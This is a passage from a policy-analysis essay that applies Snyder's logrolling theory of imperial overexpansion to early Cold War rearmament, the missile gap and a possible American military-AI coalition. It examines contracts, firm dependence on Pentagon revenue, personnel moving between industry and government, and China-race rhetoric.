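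Kapstein quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who said the paper was attractive because it suggested a way to spend more on defense without war, lasting deficits or crushing taxes. This closely resembles the claim on Snyder's list that a policy involves no tradeoffs.

Benjamin Fordham's *Building the Cold War Consensus* (1998) shows that rearmament under Truman involved large tradeoffs. The book combines a statistical analysis of the economic interests behind support for Truman's foreign policy with a history of the period from the summer of 1949 to the winter of 1951. Businesses and regions that depended on world markets tended to support rearmament. Those that sold mainly at home and worried most about the power of labor unions would have opposed it, but in Fordham's account, Truman won enough of them over by giving up much of the Fair Deal, his program of social reform, which included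 national health insurance. He also went along with conservative demands for a campaign against radicals in the unions and elsewhere.

In some respects, this is better evidence of logrolling than the German case, because the administration gave up things it is known to have wanted. The anti-radical campaign also hurt the administration itself, since Senator Joseph McCarthy aimed many of his accusations at the State Department. But the trade Fordham describes was between a foreign program and domestic ones, so it does not show that the foreign program was a mistake. The Korean War also complicates the argument, because it would have raised military spending under almost any coalition. The coalition better explains why so much of the money went to a general buildup, including in Europe, and which domestic programs were sacrificed for it.

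Others accept that NSC-68 mattered but disagree about its purpose. Curt Cardwell, in *NSC 68 and the Political Economy of the Early Cold War*, argues that its aim was less to contain communism than to save the new world economy on which American prosperity depended. If so, NSC-68 served a single broad goal, and logrolling is less important to the explanation. Mark Montgomery (2026), in *A Strategy for Winning the Cold War*, defends NSC-68 as a response to a dangerous gap between what the United States wanted to achieve and what it was paying for. The West eventually prevailed without a direct war between the superpowers. This counts against calling the whole program overexpansion, although it does not show that every part of it, or the war in Vietnam, was necessary.

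### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union was behind the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads, but many Americans believed it was far ahead. This error grew out of an earlier one about bombers, as the journalist Fred Kaplan explains in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA.

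At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American officers counted 28 new long-range bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice that number, and official forecasts rose, predicting 500 bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then examined the numbers painted on the planes' tails. Some ended in 10 to 14 or 20 to 24, but none ended in 15 to 19. The factory was apparently building planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

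The forecast of 500 Soviet bombers lost credibility in 1957, just as the Soviets tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November, intelligence analysts forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962. Kaplan says that there was no solid evidence for this figure and that Air Force intelligence had essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. Both forecasts rested on the belief that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack and would build what they needed as soon as they could.

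The following table compares forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with later findings. The 1960 forecasts are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September 1961 figures are from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a joint estimate by the intelligence agencies from which the Air Force dissented. The last row uses a later estimate that the State Department also published.

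| Who made the estimate, and when | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later findings | 4 | 105–120 |

Every 1960 forecast of the number of Soviet ICBMs in 1961 was far too high, even the lowest. Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles* also puts the true number at four. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so the Soviets waited for a better one. The United States had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959 and never had fewer than the Soviets during the supposed gap, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

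The September 1961 estimate also confirmed that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. American leaders therefore had good reason to worry about their allies' safety, even while they exaggerated the missile threat to the United States.

The Air Force had the most to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missiles, which would justify building more American ones. Convair, which built the Atlas missile, had a similar interest. One of its executives, Thomas Lanphier, had been an aide to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions. In 1958 Lanphier told Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests, and the two men took the complaint to Allen Dulles, the agency's director. The CIA had counted six ICBM tests. Lanphier objected that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was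 ready, so a count of six was inconsistent with the forecast that the Soviets would soon deploy a hundred missiles. He was right about the inconsistency, but the CIA took months to accept that the (correct) count meant the forecast was wrong.

John F. Kennedy also campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gained from it too, and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. The bluff helped his American opponents win support for a larger arsenal, which left the Soviet Union worse off.

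The case shows threat inflation clearly, but it is weak evidence of a logrolling coalition. The Air Force, Convair and the Democrats all benefited from the same high estimate, so none of them had to support something it disliked in return for a favor. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, argued that the estimate was too high. This rivalry produced the more accurate estimate, but secrecy kept the disagreement from the public and most of Congress. Even RAND's analysts, whose research institute worked for the Air Force, generally saw only the higher figures.

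Self-interest does not explain the whole error either. The CIA had no missiles to promote, and it too forecast 150 launchers. Bird and Bird describe the estimates as reasonable given Soviet secrecy, but find that the worst exaggerations came from the service that stood to benefit. An agency's interest in an estimate is a reason to check it, but does not show whether it is right. Many officials dismissed the low Army and Navy figures because those services had an obvious motive for understating the threat, yet those figures turned out to be the closest to the truth.

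Better information ended the argument over the missile gap. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the earlier spy-plane flights together. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for Western intelligence, reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. By that September, the official estimates no longer showed a gap. The United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles, and nobody can know how many it would have built if the early forecasts had been accurate.

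### Eisenhower's warning

President Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap from the start, partly because an aide had investigated how the bomber gap arose. He could not explain his doubts fully in public without revealing the spy planes. On January 17, 1961, three days before leaving office, he warned Americans in a televised address against the "unwarranted influence" of the military-industrial complex, his name for the large military establishment and the arms industry that supplied it. In the same address, given in full in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*, he called the Soviet threat real and the new arms industry necessary.

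In a less quoted passage, Eisenhower warned that research had become so expensive that government contracts might come to dominate the country's scholars. He also saw an opposite danger, that "public policy could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Officials who depend on experts to judge what a technology can do, and what an enemy might do with it, may find it hard to refuse what the experts recommend. The missile gap was a recent example, although scientists and photo analysts also did much to expose it as false.

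In his *Farewell Address*, Eisenhower feared that the military and its suppliers would gain too much influence. He did not describe a logroll, because he did not say that they had different aims or traded favors. According to Teaching American History's introduction to the speech, his own reliance on nuclear weapons helped the military-industrial complex grow.

### Criticisms of *Myths of Empire*

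In *Realism and Domestic Politics*, a 1992 review essay in *International Security*, Fareed Zakaria challenged Snyder's assumption that the international system usually punishes aggression. That assumption leads Snyder to treat large-scale expansion as a malfunction with a domestic cause. Zakaria objected that the system also gives rising states opportunities and reasons to expand, and that scholars should work out how much these outside pressures explain before turning to domestic politics. According to FEE's review of his later book, *From Wealth to Power*, Zakaria contrasts "classical realism", in which nations expand whenever they can, with "defensive realism", in which they expand when they feel threatened.

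Zakaria's view explains a good deal about Germany. Its industry was outgrowing those of its neighbors, so it would probably have sought more influence under any government, and other countries would probably have become nervous. His view has more trouble explaining why Germany antagonized Britain and Russia at the same time. Otto von Bismarck, who unified Germany, had isolated his opponents and fought them one by one. A government that simply wanted more power had good reason to copy him, and Snyder can explain why Bismarck's successors did not. The two accounts are partly compatible, since rising power explains Germany's ambition and domestic bargains explain why it pursued that ambition so badly.

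Critics can also object that people usually recognize overexpansion only after it has failed. If Germany had won quickly in 1914, its war plan might now look brilliant. Snyder tries to meet this problem by asking what leaders could have known when they decided. In some cases there is good evidence of this, as when critics of the German fleet predicted the British response. But the method still leaves room for dispute, even about his own judgments. In 1991 he concluded that the Gulf War had involved no disproportion between costs and benefits. The American Conservative calls this premature, because the war began three decades of American military involvement in Iraq. Both assessments could be reasonable, since they cover different periods.

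The choice of cases also limits the theory. Kelly points out that only Japan is non-Western and that Snyder excludes pre-industrial empires. Snyder can still compare Germany and Japan, which ruined themselves through war, with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which did not. But these countries differ in many ways, and five cases are too few to show which differences mattered most. Germany and Japan had cartelized systems, for example, but they were also latecomers to empire with fewer secure supplies of raw materials than their main rivals.

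Another problem, which Kelly also criticizes, is the number of steps in the theory. If the chain from late industrialization to a losing war has six steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain occurs only about 26 percent of the time. An advantage of a long chain is that researchers can check each step separately, but there is a greater risk that someone who wants the theory to succeed will count a case as support when only two or three steps are present. Britain lacked the cartels, the missile gap did not involve the trade of favors, and the Soviet Union lacked the competing groups for long periods.

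### What the record supports in a new case

These cases cannot show how likely a new coalition is to lead its country into disaster, but they give good reason to investigate when a few organized groups control both a policy and most of the information about it. An investigator should look first for the trade itself. Fordham's account of 1950 is a useful standard because it identifies what each side wanted and what it gave up.

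The American record is also the best available guide to another American case, and it is much less catastrophic than the German one. Snyder described American overexpansion as "moderate and self-correcting". The American Conservative argues that the later wars in Afghanistan and Iraq have shown it is not self-correcting. Even in Snyder's more hopeful version, the correction could be slow and expensive. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years and ended when satellites could photograph the supposed missile sites. The Vietnam War lasted much longer, and the claim that American credibility depended on it could not be checked in the same way.

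## Which firms and agencies would belong to an AI coalition, and what does each want?

An AI coalition of the kind Snyder describes could include at least nine groups, from chip designers to the officials who license chip exports. Most of them talk about competition with China, but they want different things from it.

Much of the evidence comes from three investigations. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, analyzes Pentagon contract data. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) traces how technology firms gained influence over military purchasing. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that journalists obtained by suing the government.

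### What each group wants

The table gives each group's main aim and a statement or act that reveals its preferences. Groups seldom announce what they would make concessions to avoid, so the third column is partly inferred from what they have resisted.

| Group | Main aim | What it would pay to avoid | Statement or act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers, mainly Nvidia | Selling to every large buyer, including those in China | Export limits that push Chinese buyers toward Chinese chips | Nvidia has argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips |
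| Frontier AI companies | Money, computing power and freedom to build more capable models | Rules that slow them down | Leading companies present heavy regulation as a danger to national security, Emile Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
| Cloud and data-center owners, such as Amazon and Microsoft | Large, long-term customers | Expensive data centers standing idle | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, according to Toh and Ayoub |
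| New defense firms, such as Palantir and Anduril | A bigger share of the military budget | Slow purchasing rules that favor established suppliers | Palantir sued the government in 2016 to win an Army contract, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts |
| Older contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and RTX | Long production runs | Losing a major weapons program | They spread their factories across many congressional districts, according to Toh and Ayoub |
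| Venture investors, such as Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz | Selling their stakes at a profit | Start-ups running out of money before the military places a large order | Andreessen Horowitz complained that the current system locks innovative founders out, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports |
| The Pentagon | A military advantage | Depending on suppliers that can restrict how it uses their technology | It insists on freedom from company policies that limit lawful military uses, according to Toh and Ayoub |
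| Intelligence agencies | Better ways to collect and analyze information | Missing a useful technology developed outside the government | Their investment fund, In-Q-Tel, put about $2 million into Palantir early on, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
| Export-control offices | Keeping advanced chips away from China's military | Smuggling and resale through other countries | The Commerce Department imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022 |

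Members of the same group often disagree. The head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has argued for a new agency to oversee frontier AI, so not every frontier AI company is hostile to regulation. The companies also differ over how much say they want in how the military uses their models, a disagreement that led to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in early 2026.

Old and new contractors compete for the same budget. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, complains that when the military tried to modernize in the past, it mostly bought better versions of the weapons it already had. Fortune describes the new firms as frustrated with the Pentagon's methods even as they seek its contracts. But the five largest contractors have also invested in defense start-ups through their own venture funds, so they stand to gain something even if the newcomers win more of the budget.

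The preferences of the export-control offices are the hardest to establish. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most of the chip controls, but it answers to the president, so the 2022 rules may reflect the Biden White House's aims more than the bureau's own. President Trump has since relaxed those rules. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) traces the controls to a fear that American chips would help modernize China's armed forces. An official who holds that view has little reason to welcome Nvidia's sales to China, even if the official and the company agree about American leadership in AI.

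### How much the military spends on AI

No one outside the government can give a single figure for military spending on AI. Toh and Ayoub explain that AI is now part of many weapons and office systems, and that the intelligence agencies can keep their AI spending secret. The nearest public figure for fiscal 2026 is the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems. That request covers whole drones as well as the software that guides them, but leaves out AI in many other programs.

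Toh and Ayoub also estimate that programs for autonomous systems and intelligence analysis could eventually cost more than $75 billion. But some of this money may never reach the companies. The estimate includes an Army contract of up to $22 billion for Microsoft to build augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army moved the contract to Anduril.

The budget request for fiscal 2027 is much larger. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and the software to coordinate them. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's acting comptroller gave a figure of $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supply lines under attack. The two figures probably describe mostly the same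 money, since they differ by $1 billion and $1 billion of the group's request is in the ordinary budget.

Much of the new technology money depends on a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) lists $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy. That money is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants Congress to pass through reconciliation. The package also includes $4.2 billion for the Pentagon's own AI infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. That program had no funding in the previous two years.

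These requests show what the Pentagon wants, and Congress may grant much less. AI firms have secured far less than these requests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted $5.8 billion earmarked for nine notable AI firms in the last fiscal year, less than 1 percent of a military budget of nearly $1 trillion.

### How far each firm depends on the military

A company that earns 1 percent of its income from the Pentagon can refuse it far more easily than one that earns most of its income there. The table compares each company's military contracts with its total revenue, which comes from its published accounts. The military figures for RTX and Palantir come from Toh and Ayoub. Those for the three technology giants are older and come from the nonprofit Tech Inquiry, as cited in González's *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*.

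| Company | Period | Military contracts | Total revenue | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX | 2025 | $35 billion | $89 billion | 40% |
| Palantir | 2025 | $0.9 billion | $4.5 billion | 20% |
| Microsoft | 2018–2022 | $13.5 billion | $746 billion | 2% |
| Amazon | 2018–2022 | $10.2 billion | $1,883 billion | 0.5% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 2018–2022 | $4.3 billion | $1,022 billion | 0.4% |

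The shares are rough because government fiscal years differ from company ones, and contract data record money the government has committed, which a company may receive later. These differences probably explain why Lockheed Martin's $76 billion in contracts for fiscal 2025 slightly exceeds its total sales of about $75 billion that year. Lockheed depends almost entirely on the United States and allied governments, while RTX depends on them less because it also makes engines for airliners.

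Palantir's 20 percent understates its dependence on the state, since it also sells to civilian agencies and foreign governments. Governments provide a little over half its revenue in total. Anduril had $912 million in Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2025. It is private and does not publish full accounts, but nearly all its business is with governments.

Military work is a small share of the technology giants' revenue, and has probably stayed so. Alphabet took in about $400 billion in 2025. Even if Google had won the whole $9 billion cloud contract and collected it all in one year, that would have added only about 2 percent to Alphabet's revenue. Secret contracts could raise the figure somewhat. In 2020 the intelligence agencies chose five companies for a cloud program reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars, but that sum is spread over 15 years.

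The frontier AI companies are in a similar position. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025. Its original Pentagon contract pays at most $200 million over two years, a yearly average of less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue.

Nvidia does not report its military sales separately, and nearly all its revenue comes from commercial data centers. It still depends on the security agencies because it needs the government's permission to sell advanced chips in China. This gives it strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

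The small shares help explain Google's response in 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and lost little money. Palantir, Amazon and others continued the work, and Maven is now a permanent program.

Venture investors depend on military spending that has not happened yet. According to the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, the main investors in military technology include Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, whose investments include Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX. A funding round in 2026 valued Anduril at $60 billion, about 66 times its Pentagon contracts for the previous fiscal year. That price makes sense only if sales grow enormously. Many other investors are also betting on such growth. Venture investment in defense technology rose from about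 $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to the data company PitchBook.

In The Economist's *Defence tech is blowing up Silicon Valley’s beliefs*, Shyam Sankar of Palantir warns that the defence-tech boom will not last unless the government makes the venture model work. The article adds that start-ups can compete for only a small share of military spending. If the budget stopped growing, Lockheed could rely on existing orders for years, but many start-ups would fail. Venture investors and the start-ups they own therefore have the strongest financial interest in a long rivalry with China.

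### What else the technology giants might gain

If military contracts bring the technology giants so little money, the companies must have another reason to want them. Bego suggests the reason may be the prospect of a government rescue. Investors have begun to doubt whether the enormous spending on AI will pay off, and if they lose confidence, a government that considers AI vital to national security may feel pressure to prop up the market. Bego notes that the biggest spenders already seek government contracts and support. This motive is speculative, because the companies have never needed such a rescue.

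The government may need the companies more than the contract figures suggest. In *Blurring Boundaries*, Coveri, Cozza and Guarascio (2025) argue that the American military and the big digital platforms depend on each other. They give three causes: military research helped create the platforms, the platforms control critical technology and infrastructure, and the platforms serve as the government's "eyes and ears" at home and abroad. The government may therefore be reluctant to break up a company whose servers store government intelligence.

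This argument identifies a motive without showing that the companies act on it. Governments also depend on electricity companies and still regulate them heavily. To show that dependence protects companies from regulation, a study would have to find cases in which officials weakened a rule because they needed a particular supplier.

### The July 2025 contracts

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The stated purpose was to speed up the department's use of advanced AI, including "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision (CDAO 2025). The announcement gave few details of the work the companies would do.

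The papers that Biddle describes give some details, although officials redacted many pages. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four contracts include a provision for sharing data and expertise in both directions. The papers also provide for mission briefings and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated operation.

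Beyond the fee, such an exchange lets the military find out early what new models can do, and lets the companies learn what the military needs before they bid for larger contracts. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the papers appear to be the first to spell out how closely the two sides work together.

OpenAI's ties to the military grew closer still on February 27, 2026, when a contract amendment covered the use of its models on classified networks. Under the amendment, OpenAI places engineers inside the military to help personnel use the system, and they can work in combat commands. Officials blacked out the amendment's entire section on oversight of the system. OpenAI says the signed agreement bars using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

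There is also evidence that the Pentagon and OpenAI disagreed over how often models should refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was the Pentagon's draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. The Pentagon says that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. Whichever account is right, the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

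In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements to use the systems of seven companies on classified networks. DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. SpaceX had absorbed xAI that February, so every company from the July 2025 group took part except Anthropic. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Because it had several suppliers, it could replace one it found too restrictive.

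The Pentagon has made itself more dependent on Palantir. In August 2026 it gave the company up to $244 million of work without competitive bidding. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that a memo ordered agencies to find uses for Palantir's software but did not give the justifications legally required for such awards. Other firms rely on Palantir too. Toh and Ayoub note that the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI use its technology, and that Anthropic's models reached the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems.

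All these contracts tie the companies to the Pentagon, but selling a service for a fee is not logrolling.

### People who move between firms and government

Several senior officials in the second Trump administration came from technology firms or the funds that invest in them.

| Person | Business background | Government post |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Feinberg | Co-founder of a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors | Deputy secretary of defense |
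| Michael Obadal | Senior director at Anduril | Undersecretary of the Army |
| Michael Kratsios | Executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data and sells AI to the military | President's science and technology adviser |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist with defense investments | White House adviser on AI, later co-chair of the president's science council |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | Member of the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon |

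In 2025 the Army also made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit that advises it on AI. They came from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. The Army says the executives take no part in its contracts with companies. Toh and Ayoub reply that the executives' advice could still lead the Army to buy more of what their employers sell.

People also move from government to industry. Brose was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee before he joined Anduril, and Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined Amazon's board in 2020. Eric Schmidt, who had previously run Google, had a venture firm that invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission pressed for faster adoption of military AI, and in 2021 Congress wrote more than 100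 of its recommendations into law.

These careers do not prove that anyone acted corruptly. Obadal promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and to stay out of most decisions that affect the company. A government that wants to buy AI also needs officials who understand it, and most such people work in the industry. These careers are more likely to affect which ideas seem sensible inside the Pentagon. An official who has spent years at a start-up may sincerely believe that slow purchasing is the military's main problem, and rules about stock ownership cannot change that belief.

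New defense firms and venture investors are well represented in top Pentagon posts, but frontier AI companies and chip designers have few former employees there. Nvidia's influence on export policy, for example, must come mainly through other channels.

### Is the state drawing in the firms?

Some writers think the government is capturing technology companies, though most worry about the reverse. In an October 2026 article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, Matthew Petti argues that military spending has pulled technology firms away from consumers and back toward government contracts. Petti draws on the journalist Sharon Weinberger's book *Valley of Death*. The venture capitalist Clayton Williams told Weinberger that five years ago all the drone companies in Williams's portfolio wanted to make deliveries for firms like Walmart. They now put the military first and get 90 percent of their revenue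 from it.

The government sought out these companies. In a 2015 speech at Stanford University, Secretary of Defense Ash Carter promised to rebuild the Pentagon's ties with Silicon Valley. He opened an office nearby, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, to sign contracts with technology firms in months instead of years. Lauren Dailey, who worked there on purchasing, later said that the Pentagon was "not even an important minority buyer" in Silicon Valley and had to change to attract sellers.

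The government may soon own part of the industry too. The Department of War wants $1 billion for a fund that would invest in AI hardware, among many other things, and it plans to take stakes in companies. As a part owner, the department could influence what a company makes. But it would also profit when the company grew, which could make officials less willing to cancel that company's contracts.

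In the London Review of Books, Laleh Khalili doubts the story that the Pentagon is wooing a reluctant Silicon Valley, and calls it part of a "mirror world". Good evidence supports her. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists shows that Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and Schmidt had all urged the Pentagon to make more use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual rules on competition and disputes. The Pentagon signed about 1,700 of these in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software.

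Both accounts may be right about different periods, since the Pentagon did much of the courting in 2015 and the companies were asking for more by 2025. In the podcast *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes*, Weinberger and Panter (2026) discuss Weinberger's view that the technology industry split from the military more over money than ideology. If so, the companies stayed away while consumers paid better and came back when military budgets and investors' interest grew.

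Snyder's theory depends less on who approached whom than on whether each side can refuse. A drone start-up that gets 90 percent of its revenue from the military is close to being a client, and will probably support whatever the Pentagon wants to buy. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could give up their military contracts with little financial loss, so anyone who wants their support has to offer them something. But the government has other powers it can use even against companies like these. After Anthropic insisted on limits to military use, the Trump administration declared the company a supply-chain risk and tried to ban it from all government work.

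## What favors have these groups traded?

American AI policy since 2017 includes one likely trade of favors, over chip factories, though no documents or participants confirm that trade or any other. There has been a great deal of lobbying, much of it using the same warning about China, but showing a trade requires evidence that at least one group backed something it would otherwise have opposed or ignored, and got something else in return.

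### What would count as evidence

To show that groups traded favors, an investigator needs to know what each group wanted beforehand, what it later supported, and why its position changed. Fordham's account of 1950 meets this standard because Truman's wish for national health insurance was public long before he gave it up for rearmament.

Many political events look like trades but aren't. Two groups may support a policy because both gain from it, as the Air Force and Convair did with the missile gap. An industry may lobby alone and win. A compromise is easy to confuse with a logroll because both sides give something up in each. If an admiral wants 20 ships and the treasury wants 10, they may settle on 15, a compromise on a single question. In a logroll, the admiral gets all 20 ships and in return supports a tariff he thinks is foolish. The difference matters for Snyder's theory because logrolls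 enlarge policies that compromises would tend to shrink.

Each episode in AI policy can receive one of four grades:

- Shown trade: documents or participants confirm the exchange.
- Likely trade: a group accepts something it dislikes and gets something it wants in the same deal or at about the same time, but nobody confirms that one was the price of the other.
- Parallel lobbying: several groups press for the same policy, each for its own reasons.
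- No evidence: the groups did not cooperate, or only one of them took part.

A lack of evidence should count for less here than in an older case. Fordham published almost fifty years after the events he described, while the people who made AI policy in 2025 have had little time to write memoirs.

### Who promoted the story of a race

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is a historical study of who promoted the idea of an AI race with China between 2017 and 2025, and why. It traces how the technology industry used the idea in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and which policies the industry used it to support. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws heavily on the study, gives these examples among others.

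| Year | Who made the argument | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors | Lighter regulation after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data |
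| 2019 | Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned of China's ambitions | Technology companies' help with military AI |
| 2023 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake | A trillion-dollar program of data centers and power plants |
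| 2025 | The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about a race with China | Fewer state laws on AI |

Some of these people also had money at stake. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal the year before Wang testified. Soon after his essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. But the argument did not always persuade officials. One who heard Altman's claim about China concluded that it was a sales pitch.

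The examples fit Snyder's idea of a shared justification, since people with different aims all used the same one, but they do not include a trade, because each person asked for something for his own side. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If that is true, a group has less need of partners.

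Other researchers agree about where the story came from. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the power of technology companies, told the House in a written submission that its 2019 report had identified the technology industry and the defense establishment as the loudest voices promoting it. The institute adds that companies and officials have since applied the argument to competition rules, data privacy and industrial policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, says the story of a race to superintelligence was constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors".

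A collection of statements about China cannot show how often companies lobbied without mentioning it, or whether the argument changed any official's mind. In a discussion published by Brookings, a speaker named Edelman denied that the race drives most American policy and said people overuse the explanation because it is simple. Many officials also seem to have believed in the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios report saying that President Biden's senior officials were even blunter about beating China in private than in public. Officials and executives who sincerely share a fear can act on it together without trading favors.

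Hashim and the study's three other co-authors are not neutral about the race, and Hashim edits Transformer, the outlet that publicized the study. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded CSET and RAND, two research organizations that Liu's article links to the Biden administration's chip controls. Transformer discloses these connections. Liu's article is fairly critical of the network Coefficient Giving supported, so there is no obvious sign that the funder shaped its conclusions.

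### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to advise the government on AI and defense. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and the other commissioners included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as former defense officials. The commission would have been a convenient place for these groups to trade favors.

Its final report, in 2021, warned that China's plans and progress should concern all Americans. Transformer lists four of the main recommendations:

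- More federal money for AI research. Companies, universities and government laboratories all stood to gain, and taxpayers would pay.
- A fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Pentagon would gain technology and the companies would gain sales. Older contractors might lose orders if the money came from existing programs.
- Closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers. The same groups would benefit.
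- Tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Officials who wanted to slow China's progress would benefit, while the companies that make the equipment would lose sales.

Only the export controls had a clear cost for an American technology industry. That industry makes chipmaking equipment, and its large firms, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, had nobody on the commission. Amazon and Microsoft could easily accept the controls because they do not sell such equipment. The commissioners seem to have combined projects that their own organizations liked or did not mind, and passed the costs to others. This is parallel lobbying, even though it took place within a single body.

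The results were mixed. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The export controls on advanced chips for China took effect in October 2022, and Jason Matheny, a former member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, was among the officials whose work led to them.

The likely trade was the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed in August 2022. The commission had also urged subsidies for making chips in the United States, and the act provided $39 billion to build and expand factories. Companies that took the money had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. To get the subsidies, the chipmakers accepted unwanted limits on their business in China. Some members of Congress would have been reluctant to give public money to profitable companies that might then invest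 in China, but they got those limits in return.

The law records the terms, but it does not prove that either side changed its position because of them, and governments routinely attach conditions to grants. The deal also did not secure the industry's consent to the export controls of October 2022. Most of the subsidies were for companies that own factories, such as Intel, while Nvidia, which owns none, lost sales in China. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) places the CHIPS Act in a longer history, in which the technology industry and the security agencies grew closer under President Reagan in the 1980s, which would explain the subsidies without any special bargain.

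### What the companies asked for in 2025

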